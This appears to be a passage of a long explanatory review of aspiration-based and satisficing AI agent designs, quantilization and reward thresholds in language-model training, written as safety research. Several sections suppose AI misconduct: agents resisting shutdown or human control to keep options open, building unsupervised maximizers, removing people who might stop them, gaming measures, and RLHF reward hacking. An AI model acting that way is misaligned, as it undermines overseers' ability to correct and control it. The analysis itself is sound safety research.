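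The feasible combinations also form a convex set. With a single measure, this set is an interval with two ends, but with two or more it can have many corners, and the agent would need to know them all for every state and action. Dima and colleagues therefore replace the set with a simplex, the simplest shape with as many dimensions as there are measures. A simplex for d measures has d + 1 corners, so it is a triangle for two measures and a four-cornered pyramid for three. Each corner is the combination of expected totals that one reference policy achieves.

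Suppose three reference policies lead to no apples for €0, 10 apples for €10 and 10 apples for €20. To average 6 apples for €8, an agent can follow them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. These weights locate a point in the triangle whose corners are the three outcomes, just as "halfway up" locates a point in an interval. When the agent takes an action and arrives in a new state, it moves the center of its aspiration to the point in the new state's triangle with the same weights as the center had in the action's triangle.

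The agent uses the weights only to pass on aspirations. To choose an action, it goes through these steps:

1. Draw a line from the center of the aspiration set to each corner of the state's simplex, and list the actions whose own simplices touch that line.
2. Pick one action from each list and one more from all available actions. The safety criteria can guide every pick.
3. For each picked action, slide a copy of the aspiration set until it fits into the action's simplex, and shrink it if necessary.
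4. Find probabilities for which the mixture of these copies lies inside the original set, and give the free pick as much probability as possible.
5. Draw an action, take it, and fit its set into the next state's simplex in the same way.

Step 4 always has a solution because the lists together cover every direction, so the agent can offset any pick with picks from the other lists. If the world model is correct and the initial simplex overlaps the aspiration set, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall inside that set. Dima and colleagues also prove that for every feasible aspiration there are reference policies whose simplex overlaps it, and that these can be policies that always take the same action in a given state.

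A measure can also be 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so that its expected total is the probability of the event. A designer could then require at least a 95% chance that a delivery arrives and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. In the climate example, an aspiration for the average temperature permits a gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, but using two more measures to limit the probability of each disaster would exclude it. The designer has to think of these disasters in advance, and the world model has to predict them.

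### Computing cost and tests

For each reference policy, the agent goes once through every possible combination of state, action and next state. After that, the work at each step doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, with at most the fourth power of the number of measures. Going from two measures to four can therefore make a decision take up to 16 times as much computation. This growth is manageable for a handful of measures.

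To find suitable reference policies, the agent starts with a random direction in the space of measures, computes a policy whose totals lie roughly in that direction from the target, and checks whether the totals of the policies found so far surround the target. If they don't, it computes another policy whose totals lie roughly on the opposite side of the target from those it has. Dima and colleagues have no proof of how many attempts this takes, but they calculate that it would take 2d + 1 on average for d measures if the policies' totals lay in random directions around the target.

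They tested this on random decision trees with ten steps, two actions in each state and two possible outcomes for each action, which gives about a million final states. Each outcome added a random amount between 0 and 1 to every measure, and the target was a total of 5 for each. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures from one to eight. With d measures, the average number of attempts was below 2d + 1, so eight measures took fewer than 17 on average. The target was easy, however, because ten random amounts between 0 and 1 add up to 5 on average, so even an agent acting at random would come close. A target near the edge of what is feasible has fewer policies beyond it and could take many more attempts.

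Dima and colleagues also recorded a single run in a grid of 25 squares with two measures. Over ten steps, the aspiration set shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. Neither test measures whether the safety criteria make the agent's behavior safer. The paper supports its claims about expected totals with proofs and uses simulations only for the search for reference policies. They corrected the paper slightly in February 2025.

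### Learning the values from experience

Without a world model, an agent has to learn from experience what return to expect from each action. Clément Dumas tried this in 2023 during a two-month internship with Heitzig, before the project turned to planning. He started from Q-learning, the method behind the DQN. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimated return of the action the agent took towards the reward plus the highest estimated return in the next state.

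His first version replaces the highest estimate with a point between the lowest and the highest. A fraction λ sets where this point lies, so λ = 1 gives a maximizer and λ = 0 a minimizer. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every λ. But the designer can't tell from λ what return to expect. If an agent has to choose the better of two actions twice in a row to earn 20, its average return is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5 instead of 10. In Dumas's experiments, the return grew linearly with λ in a repeated bandit problem. In a small boat race, it appeared to grow with the square of λ. In an empty room where the only reward is at the exit, the results were noisy and even the ordinary DQN was unstable.

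The designer should therefore specify the return itself, and the agent has to update this target at each step. Dumas compared two ways to do this. One is to subtract each reward from the aspiration, which can't guarantee that the average return matches the original target. The other is the planner's rescaling, which requires the agent to learn three estimates for each action: its return under the current policy, its return if the next action is the best available, and its return if the next action is the worst available.

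Rescaling does better in theory but did worse in the experiments. Dumas built a version that could blend the two rules and trained it for ten aspirations at each setting. It came closest to its targets when it relied mostly on subtraction. With rescaling, poor early estimates led to poor behavior, and the agent got stuck in that behavior as it explored less. In the bandit problem, he could partly correct for estimates that were too low. The agent then began each episode with the best arms, overshot its aspiration, and gradually learned to avoid rewards late in the episode until the average was about right.

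*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a blog post about the same work, traces the difficulty to the agent's need for accurate estimates of how much each action is worth, whereas a maximizer only has to rank the best action first. Suppose the true values are 2 and 10 and the aspiration is 4, but the agent estimates the values at 1 and 5. It takes the second action with a probability of (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 75%, so its average return is 8, twice the aspiration. If its estimates were 1 and 3, both would be below the aspiration, and Dumas's agent would take the action with the highest estimate, for a return of 10. The agent is most likely to overshoot early in training, when underestimates are common.

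Near the end of the internship, Dumas tried to separate the problems by training two agents with different fixed values of λ and using their estimates as the lower and upper limits for a third agent, which needs no training. The designer can then change the aspiration at any time. In the bandit problem and the boat race, both trained agents had settled on their final policies after 100,000 steps, but their estimates were still too low for rescaling to work. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction. Both rules still performed poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspects, but didn't test, that one agent mostly learned to linger in a corner while the other headed for the exit, which would leave each with poor estimates for the places it seldom visited.

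He concluded that his algorithms weren't stable enough to replace ordinary Q-learning. His experiments measured only how close the agents came to the chosen return, not whether they misbehaved less than a maximizer. Dima and colleagues are more optimistic. They say preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that learning is viable, but they give no figures. They also expect their method to need less training than an earlier one for convex sets of acceptable rewards, which appears to take up to about 1/ε² rounds of learning for an error of ε. For an error of 0.01, that would be about 10,000 rounds. Their own method would need about seven reference policies for three measures, if their estimate of 2d + 1 policies for d measures holds. A DQN prompted with a target would still be a small network, and work on larger models that predict actions from a desired return is separate.

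### Forgone return and errors in the model

An agent that meets its aspiration gives up a known amount of return:

forgone return = highest feasible expected return − aspiration

With an aspiration of 2.5 apples, the robot forgoes 3.5 apples per trip, or 182 over 52 weekly trips. Its standard regret therefore grows linearly, like that of a satisficer that settles below the best arm. The satisficer may happen to settle on an arm far above S, whereas this agent gives up the whole difference between the best expected return and its aspiration by design. Whether the loss matters depends on what the return measures. A household that eats 21 apples a week has no use for 60, and maximizing a quantity like body weight isn't desirable, but forgone revenue is a real cost to a company.

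The formula assumes the world model is correct. Suppose the robot's model gives the bus a two-in-three chance of reaching the market, but the true chance is one in two. The robot still aims for 3.75 apples on arrival, so it averages about 1.9 apples instead of 2.5. The algorithm doesn't correct this during the trip, because the agent passes its aspirations on by comparing intervals from the same faulty model.

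The household's weekly adjustment helps, but not enough. If the robot brings home 25% less than planned on every trip, the stock falls to zero and the target rises to 26 apples. The robot then returns with 19.5 on average, and the household runs out every week. To fix this, someone has to correct the model.

A model that overestimates the maximum can also cause the agent to maximize. If the designer asks for 8 apples because the model predicts that the market sells 10, but it actually sells fewer than 8, the robot will buy every apple it can get and still fall short. An aspiration limits an agent only if it is well below what is feasible, and the designer has to rely on the model to know what is feasible.

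The algorithm also has to compute an interval or a simplex for every state it might reach, which is possible for a shopping trip with three states but not for most real tasks. Dima and colleagues suggest dividing a large task into levels, where a higher level picks subtasks and gives each one an aspiration set. For example, the subtask might be to buy six apples from a particular merchant, and the lower level's model would need to cover only that merchant's stall.

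## Whether giving up maximization makes an agent safer

Heitzig's team gives up some expected return in the hope of safer behavior. The argument is that a proxy reward, such as test scores as a measure of education, is reliable only within limits. The proxy and what people want tend to rise together in ordinary circumstances. At the extremes, the proxy can rise without any gain in what people want, because the plans with the highest proxy reward include some that raise only the measure. An agent that aims for an ordinary level of reward doesn't need such a plan.

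The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) reprints an example by the institute's Jessica Taylor, in which an agent has to make money on the stock market and its goal doesn't penalize causing a crash. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that strong optimization also favors staying in operation, gaining capabilities and resisting human control, since each makes more high-scoring plans available.

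*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes part of the argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. The agent can then increase the rewarded attributes by taking resources from the others. The paper derives conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, disputes these conditions but agrees that maximizing a proxy can be harmful.

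### Shopping with the wrong preferences

Heitzig's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), the series of posts about SatisfIA, includes two models of this kind of damage. In one, an agent spends a household's budget. The household's utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of each good's share of the budget. Utility is highest when the shares are proportional to the weights, but the agent has the weights wrong.

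| | Weight of good A | Weight of good B | Best share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Agent's estimate | 0.2 | 1.2 | 14% |

An agent that maximizes its own estimate spends 14% on A. The household then loses

3 × log(0.333 / 0.143) + 6 × log(0.667 / 0.857) = 2.54 − 1.51 = 1.03

which is as bad for it as an 11% cut in the whole budget.

Suppose the agent instead has an aspiration level and accepts any split with an estimated utility of at least −0.706, where the highest possible estimate is −0.574. The acceptable splits give A a share of about 4% to 33%. The household loses nothing at the upper end of this range, but at the lower end it loses as much as it would from a 39% budget cut. If the agent picks uniformly at random from the range, the average loss is 1.01, almost the same as the maximizer's. This is because the acceptable splits lie on both sides of the agent's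 mistaken optimum, and the aspiration level doesn't make the agent more likely to choose from the better side.

The aspiration level helps much more if the designers forget good A altogether. A maximizer then spends everything on B, and in this model having no A is infinitely bad. An agent that accepts any split with at least 80% for B, and again picks evenly among those splits, does about as much harm on average as a 26% budget cut, which is bad but not disastrous. The argument for giving up maximization is therefore strongest when the proxy leaves something out, because the plan a maximizer chooses is then one of the worst.

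Heitzig and Simon Dima ran simulations with random weights and random spending plans, which they ranked by estimated utility. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, higher-ranked plans were better for the household all the way to the top, so maximizing worked best. When the typical error was a factor of 20, true utility rose up to about the 950th of 1,000 plans and then fell sharply. Always taking the 95th-percentile plan beat always taking the top one. They found the effect stronger with fewer goods and with goods of similar importance. They also believe it would disappear if the agent knew how large its errors usually are and corrected for them. A designer who can estimate those errors well could therefore have the agent correct for them instead of stopping early.

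In the other model, the agent sees only a person's ranking of 20 examples and must reconstruct a utility function over five quantities. The state it rated best out of 1,000 was among the worst 200 in about 25 of 100 simulations, compared with an expected 20 for a random choice. Heitzig and Dima call this worse than random, but with only 100 simulations the difference could easily be chance. The agent's top-rated state was also among the best 100 in about 25 simulations, compared with an expected 10 for a random choice.

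### A maximizer is also good enough

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. It considers an agent that aims for an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and can rewrite its own program. Finding a good plan may be hard for this agent, but turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer find the plan may be easy. Unless others penalize maximizers, a maximizer's expected total is never lower than a satisficer's in the same position, so if any plan meets the target, becoming a maximizer does too.

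A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its target. Sally, the satisficer, wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would take the 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

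The case depends on Sally judging each choice separately. The SatisfIA planner would compute a feasibility interval of [8.5, 9] before the toss. Her aspiration of 9 is at the top of that interval, so after winning she would aim for the top of the new interval, [9, 10], and refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. But she would still be acting as a maximizer, since no other policy averages 9, so satisficing gives no protection when the aspiration level is that close to the maximum.

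When the level is lower, an agent that already expects to meet it has no need to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied to commenters that such an agent has no reason to avoid becoming one either, and that an agent content to stay as it was forever would never get anything done. A designer could forbid self-modification, and SatisfIA's working hypotheses do require a hard-coded decision algorithm. But the agent might build a separate maximizer to do its work, and Heitzig's team acknowledges that an agent might "outsource" maximization this way. Another commenter considered this the real problem, because the separate maximizer may keep working unsupervised after the agent that built it is satisfied.

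An agent that aims for an exact average can still take extreme actions. If it aspires to 20 apples, it rejects a plan to build a machine that will certainly collect 500. But it can build the machine with a probability of 4% and otherwise do nothing, which averages exactly 20. Only its other criteria for choosing actions, or a limit on the probability of extreme totals, would steer it towards an ordinary trip to the market. The totals also exclude anything the machine does after the task ends.

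By 2015 Armstrong had shifted his emphasis from what satisficers want to how many pathological plans their definition allows. *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) lists what people seem to expect of a satisficer beyond reaching its aspiration level. Agents with other goals should gain little from changing its goal or trading with it, and its existence should hardly affect how well they do. It should not greatly help a maximizer of its own goal or effectively resist a minimizer of that goal. It should not make large changes to the world for small gains.

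A commenter, Vaniver, suggested getting some of this from the order of the search. The agent would go through its options in order of effort and side effects and take the first that works. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. An agent that followed this order strictly would be minimizing effort and side effects subject to reaching the level. This is still optimization, and someone has to get a second measure right. The same difficulty came up with *Creating a satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015), which describes a maximizer operating under constraints. Taylor asked in the comments whether maximizing under those constraints would be safe.

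### Ever more certainty

Some agents count as satisficers because their utility stops rising at a certain point. An agent whose utility is 1 if it has made at least 9 paperclips and 0 otherwise gains nothing from a tenth. But it still maximizes its expected utility, which is the probability of success. The bandit objective of exceeding a threshold as often as possible is similar. If counting the paperclips again raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, the agent counts them again. Guarding the paperclips, or removing anyone who might take them, could raise it further.

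An agent that seeks certainty doesn't always have reason to seek more power. One of Armstrong's commenters argued that such an agent might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition and might fail. That risk restrains the agent only while others are strong enough to stop it.

Armstrong's own satisficer avoids the endless counting. Its target is an expected total of 9 paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But it would accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, since the expected total is 10. An agent whose utility levels off at 9 would assign that gamble almost no value.

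Requiring a minimum probability of success avoids both faults. An agent that needs a 95% chance of having at least 9 paperclips rejects the gamble, and it stops counting once it is 95% sure it has enough. Reverdy and colleagues build the same kind of requirement into their bandit learners, and SatisfIA's planner can express it by treating success as an event that must have a minimum probability. This is still a rule about which plans are acceptable, so a plan to build a maximizer can still satisfy it.

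A designer might also want the agent to stay above its level instead of reaching it once. Armstrong pointed out in the discussion that an agent required never to let its expected total fall below the level could blind itself or switch itself off after reaching it, because its expectation can't fall without new information.

### Keeping options open

An agent can bring about many outcomes if it stays switched on but only one if it shuts down, so for most goals the best outcome requires staying on. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the resulting tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on maximizing. It is enough for the decision rule to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

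Consider a simple case in which shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of three others. Each way of assigning four fixed, distinct utilities to these outcomes is a goal. The condition requires a single swap of outcomes that turns every goal for which the rule favors shutdown into one for which it favors staying on. Different goals remain different after the swap, so the rule must favor staying on for at least as many goals as it favors shutdown. If there are n such swaps and their results never overlap, the ratio is at least n to 1. For a maximizer, n is 3, because the highest utility can be moved from shutdown to any of the other three outcomes.

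The next table gives the results when three of the four utilities meet the aspiration level.

| Decision rule | Shuffles that favor staying on | Shuffles that favor shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 75% | 25% |
| Pick any acceptable outcome at random | 100% | 0% |
| Shut down whenever that is acceptable | 25% | 75% |

The random satisficer favors staying on in every shuffle because at least two of the acceptable outcomes always require it. On average it stays on 75% of the time, like the maximizer, and lowering the aspiration level further would not change that average. Turner's results cover satisficers of this type, along with random choice among plans and several other rules. On this view, agents that rank plans by expected utility are dangerous more because a slightly different goal easily redirects them than because they maximize hard.

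The satisficer in the last row fails the condition. Its preference for shutdown doesn't change when the utilities do, so no swap of outcomes reliably reverses it. Heitzig made a similar point when a reader raised Turner's result. He said it seemed to assume that the agent chooses uniformly at random among acceptable policies, whereas his agents use explicit safety criteria. In the example, staying on leaves three possible futures, so its disordering potential is log 3, or about 1.1. If an agent weights acceptable actions by e^(−potential), it shuts down 75% of the time when both actions are acceptable. Heitzig's team is also studying direct measures of an agent's power, such as the number of states it could reach. Counting those states is usually infeasible, so the team is looking for approximations.

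The theorem gives every shuffle equal weight, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will avoid shutdown. Keeping options open is also very different from taking power away from people. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results of this kind don't establish the form of power-seeking that the argument for an existential catastrophe depends on. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion about satisficing, that an aspiration level without a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans doesn't reduce the tendency to keep options open.

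### When harmful plans are common

Choosing at random among acceptable plans is reasonably safe only if few of them are harmful. Heitzig himself doubts that harmful plans are always rare enough. If 1% of the acceptable plans cause serious damage, an agent that makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of picking at least one harmful plan.

The share of qualifying plans that are harmful can also rise with the level. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 might be harmful. If 500 plans meet the level, including all 10 harmful ones, the risk is 2%. If a higher level leaves only 20 plans, and 8 of these are harmful because harmful shortcuts score well, the risk is 40%. The agent never prefers more reward to less, so the added danger comes from the high level the designer set.

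A reader of the SatisfIA posts objected with the example of an agent that has to make only a few trillion paperclips. People who learned of this goal would try to stop the agent, so its surest way to succeed may be to deprive them of the means to do so. Heitzig answered that a system should reject a task that interferes so badly with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He describes aspirations as potentially necessary for safety, but not as a complete plan for it. That position is sensible, but it makes safety depend heavily on the jury and on whatever recognizes a bad task.

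SatisfIA claims more than this on its website. It says that satisficing doesn't address Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it is a target, but that aspirations mitigate it. Its example is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing gross domestic product (GDP). But an aspiration is also a target, and an agent could meet the second condition by changing how statisticians calculate GDP. The range removes the incentive to push temperature or GDP as far as possible, but not the incentive to meet a condition in an unintended way when that is easier.

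### Optimizing the safety criteria

Dima and colleagues use a random draw to avoid maximizing a safety score. If the draw only weakly favors low penalties, bad actions remain likely, but if it strongly favors them, the agent is optimizing the score again.

Heitzig suggests setting the strength of the preference by the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. For example, an agent might have ten actions, one of them harmful. If the criteria correctly give the harmful action the worst score and the other nine share the best, the agent takes it 1.1% of the time at a ratio of 10 and about 0.01% of the time at a ratio of 1,000. But if the criteria don't capture the harm and give that action the best score while the other nine share the worst, the agent takes it 53% of the time at a ratio of 10 and 99% of the time at a ratio of 1,000. The less a designer trusts the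 criteria, the weaker the preference should therefore be.

Adding more criteria helps if they measure different dangers, but if their scores are summed, an excellent score on one can offset a terrible score on another. Heitzig considers two ways to limit this. The agent can judge each action by its worst score, or it can apply the criteria in turn, each time keeping only the actions with nearly the lowest penalty, and then choose at random from those left. Neither method detects a danger that no criterion measures. Penalties added to a maximizer's reward have the same limitation, but a maximizer may accept a higher penalty to get more reward, while an aspiration-based agent gains nothing by doing so once it can meet its aspiration.

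### Quantilization

Taylor's proposal, quantilization, limits harms that nobody has listed. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as how often a competent person would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Draw one of these, with probabilities in proportion to the base distribution.

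No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q.

If a competent person would cause a disaster with one action in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so with at most one action in 10,000. This bound holds even if every disastrous action ranks at the top, and it also covers Armstrong's scenario, as long as people very rarely build maximizers.

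*When to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results. If the designer limits how much more likely any action may become than it is in a person's ordinary behavior, no rule achieves a higher expected proxy reward than quantilization. The guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is harmful. It is less useful if a person's ordinary actions also have large benefits that the proxy leaves out, since the quantilizer may drop those actions.

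An aspiration level needs no base distribution, but on its own it gives no such bound. A satisficer that draws from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take, and keeps only actions that meet its level is a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the distribution that meets the level. If one action in ten meets it, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If only one in 10,000 does, the bound allows a 10,000-fold increase and is nearly useless. A designer could estimate this share before running the agent, which would be a good test of whether the level is modest.

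A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on its base distribution. If that distribution gives every plan the same probability, Turner's results apply to quantilizers too. The bound also weakens over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the SatisfIA planner works step by step. A designer can change it to imitate quantilization when there is only one measure.

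### Which designs are open to which objections

Designs that share the name "satisficing" differ in how they choose among acceptable plans, so the objections affect them differently.

| Design | How it chooses a plan | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a level of expected return | Any plan at or above the level | May build a maximizer, accept absurd gambles or pick a harmful plan |
| Maximizes the chance of reaching a level | The most certain plan | Seeks more certainty without end and tends to keep options open |
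| SatisfIA planner | A mix with the chosen average, guided by safety criteria | May take extreme actions with small probabilities, and depends on its criteria and world model |
| Quantilizer | A draw from the top fraction of a trusted distribution | Multiplies the harm in that distribution by up to 1/q, and by more over many steps |
| SAT-RL, RS², BLASTS, VSRL | Whatever is best by its current estimates, or nearly so once it has enough information | Those of a maximizer |

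The last row matters because its algorithms are among the best-developed in reinforcement learning. They reduce the exploration or information an agent needs, but the proxy-reward argument gives little reason to think they make it safer. A bandit rule such as SAT-UCB stops looking for better arms once it finds one that meets its target reward, and with a fixed list of arms it can't rewrite itself or build anything. It can still settle on a harmful arm and stay there as long as the reward is high enough.

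### Experiments

Outside work on language models, very few experiments bear on the safety of satisficing agents. The household simulations compare fixed choices from a ranking and include no agent that learns or acts over time. Neither Dima and colleagues' tests of their planner nor Dumas's experiments measured side effects. SatisfIA lists among its test environments AI safety gridworlds, which are small simulated tasks built to reveal unsafe behavior, but its papers and posts covered here do not compare the harm its agents cause with the harm maximizers cause.

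Such a comparison would need a task with a flawed reward and a separate measure of harm that the agent cannot see. Because an agent that does less usually causes less damage, the comparison would also have to account for how much each agent does. If a satisficer earns half the reward and causes half the damage, a maximizer that stops halfway through might do just as well. The more informative test would hold the proxy reward fixed and compare the damage done by a satisficer that chooses at random, a SatisfIA agent with safety criteria, a quantilizer and a weakened maximizer.

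## Aspiration levels in large trained models

Most methods that use aspiration levels in language models satisfice on one quantity while maximizing another. A designer can set a level for training or for generating responses after training. The level usually applies to the score of a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response. This score is a proxy reward, so the argument about flawed proxies applies to it.

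### Thresholds while the model writes

Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, cite Simon as the inspiration for SITAlign, a method that steers a model's choice of tokens without retraining it. The designer picks one reward to maximize, such as helpfulness, and sets a minimum level for each of the others, such as harmlessness. For each token, SITAlign looks for the probabilities that maximize

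average helpfulness − β × (drift from the original model)

on the condition that average harmlessness is at least S. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new token probabilities and the original ones. The helpfulness or harmlessness of a token is the score that the whole response can be expected to get if it continues with that token. The solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

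The weight λ is zero if the response meets the threshold anyway. Otherwise it is just large enough to meet it.

Suppose β is 1 and the original model considers two tokens equally likely. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −16, and the second has 0 and −8. If harmlessness didn't count, the first token would get a probability of 88%, and average harmlessness would be about −15. With a threshold of S = −12, λ rises to 0.25 and each token gets 50%. If the first token's harmlessness were −10, both tokens would be above the threshold, so λ would be zero and the first token would keep its 88%.

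SITAlign therefore satisfices on harmlessness, since exceeding S brings no further benefit, but it still maximizes helpfulness. The threshold applies only to average harmlessness. In the example, SITAlign spends half of its picks on a token with an expected harmlessness of −16, much as a mixture of arms can meet a budget on average while single rounds exceed it.

To choose each token, the method goes through these steps:

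1. Sample ten candidate tokens from the original model.
2. For each candidate and each reward, have an existing model complete the response, and score the result.
3. Estimate λ from the scores.
4. Recompute the candidates' probabilities and draw the next token.

This takes a lot of computation. With two rewards and one completion for each, a response of 100 tokens requires 2,000 completions. Finding the exact λ would add an iterative calculation at every token, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation that it can solve in one step. The response can miss the threshold if this approximation or the estimated scores are inaccurate.

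Chehade and colleagues prove bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of the best solution. They measure the shortfall in helpfulness minus the drift penalty, plus λ times the surplus in harmlessness. If λ is exact, the shortfall is at most

α × (drift of the best policy from the original model) − β × (drift of SITAlign's token choices from the baseline)

where α is the drift penalty used in training the models that complete the responses. Approximating λ adds at most

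(largest λ) × (β × a smoothness constant + the highest threshold).

The second bound is loose. Part of the theory assumes nonnegative rewards, so harmlessness scores from −36 to 0 have to move up by 36, which turns a threshold of −12 into 24. With λ = 0.25, the bound is then at least 6, although the two tokens in the example differ by only 2 in helpfulness. Extra helpfulness can also offset a missed harmlessness threshold in this measure, so neither bound guarantees that the response meets the threshold.

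The threshold of −12 comes from a small experiment. Chehade and colleagues had Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, write 20 responses to each of a set of test prompts. They sorted the responses by harmlessness score and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 rated as harmless more than 90% of the responses that scored at least −12. This supports the idea that the highest scores are unnecessary, but up to one in ten responses that meet the threshold may be harmful.

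The main test used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which contains many prompts that invite harmful answers. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the baseline model, Zephyr-7B, and the win-tie rate is the share of the method's responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the baseline's. Chehade and colleagues set the threshold so that SITAlign had a win-tie rate of 50% for harmlessness. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a 2024 multi-objective decoding method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. In a second test, with MPT-7B-Chat and a threshold on humor, SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

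However, MOD did better on harmlessness, so the two methods had different trade-offs. Different weights might have traded some of MOD's harmlessness for helpfulness and closed part of the gap. The results show that a threshold is a convenient way to choose a trade-off, but not that it achieves combinations a weighted sum can't. When Chehade and colleagues raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

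They leave open whether their method reduces the damage from maximizing a flawed reward. The method can prevent a response from sacrificing harmlessness for helpfulness, as long as the harmlessness score is accurate. But it offers little protection against flaws in the helpfulness score, because only the drift penalty limits how strongly it optimizes that score.

### Limiting the reward in training

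Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even a very well-trained reward model's scores are at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Training a chatbot to raise these scores can therefore improve its responses for a while and then make them worse, even as the scores keep rising. Symptoms of this over-optimization include stock phrases, repetition and padding.

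In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model only up to the score at which quality peaks, which they call the "proxy point". *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model:

1. Train several models to maximize the score with no penalty for drift, and check the quality of their responses with a more trusted evaluator.
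2. Find the score at which quality peaks in each run, and take the most cautious of these values as the proxy point.
3. Train a new model to stay as close as possible to its starting point, under a constraint that ties its average score to the proxy point.

Of the training methods considered here, this one comes closest to using a true aspiration level. The score only has to reach a fixed value, and the remaining optimization keeps the model close to its original behavior. The original model thus serves the same purpose as the trusted distribution in a quantilizer.

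The protection this gives depends on the aspiration level. Suppose 90% of the original model's responses are ordinary and score 1, 9% are good and score 3, and 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and score 5. The policy that reaches a given average score with the least drift multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the following shares.

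| Required average score | Ordinary responses | Good responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 (original model) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| As high as possible | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A modest aspiration level keeps exploits in the minority but still makes them 12 times as common as before. A quantilizer that drew from the top tenth of the original model's responses would do better, with 90% good responses, 10% exploits and an average score of 3.2. The least-drift policy does worse because it raises a response's probability exponentially with its score, while the quantilizer raises the probability of every response in the top tenth by the same factor.

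Finding the proxy point also requires an evaluator developers trust more than the reward model. Developers with such an evaluator could instead stop ordinary training when quality peaks. The constraint may still help, because it lets training continue without raising the reward model's score further.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself. In one experiment they capped it, for example by counting every score above 5 as 5. When they trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, a lower cap led to lower scores but better responses. A fixed cap works like an aspiration level for each response. The model is still trained to maximize its average capped reward, which favors getting as many responses as possible up to the cap. The model therefore resembles the agent that maximizes its chance of success, though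 this is less worrying in a chatbot that writes single responses than in an agent that acts in the world.

The method they recommend, Preference as Reward (PAR), levels off gradually. It compares the score with that of a response from the original model and uses

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

which can also be read as the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response. The reward is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.88 for a lead of 2 and 0.993 for a lead of 5. Extending the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but extending it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The model never becomes completely indifferent to a higher score, so PAR still maximizes, but with less and less to gain.

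Training also penalizes drift from the original model, and PAR gives this penalty more weight relative to further gains in the score as the score rises. Fu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.005. When the lead is zero, the reward rises a quarter as fast as the score, so the penalty has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.02 would if the score itself were the reward. At a lead of 5, the equivalent coefficient is about 0.75.

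Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with each reward method on about 33,000 examples. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' responses with those of Gemma2-2B before reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for five of the nine methods. The win rate comes from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and corrects for response length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

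| Method | How it changes the reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
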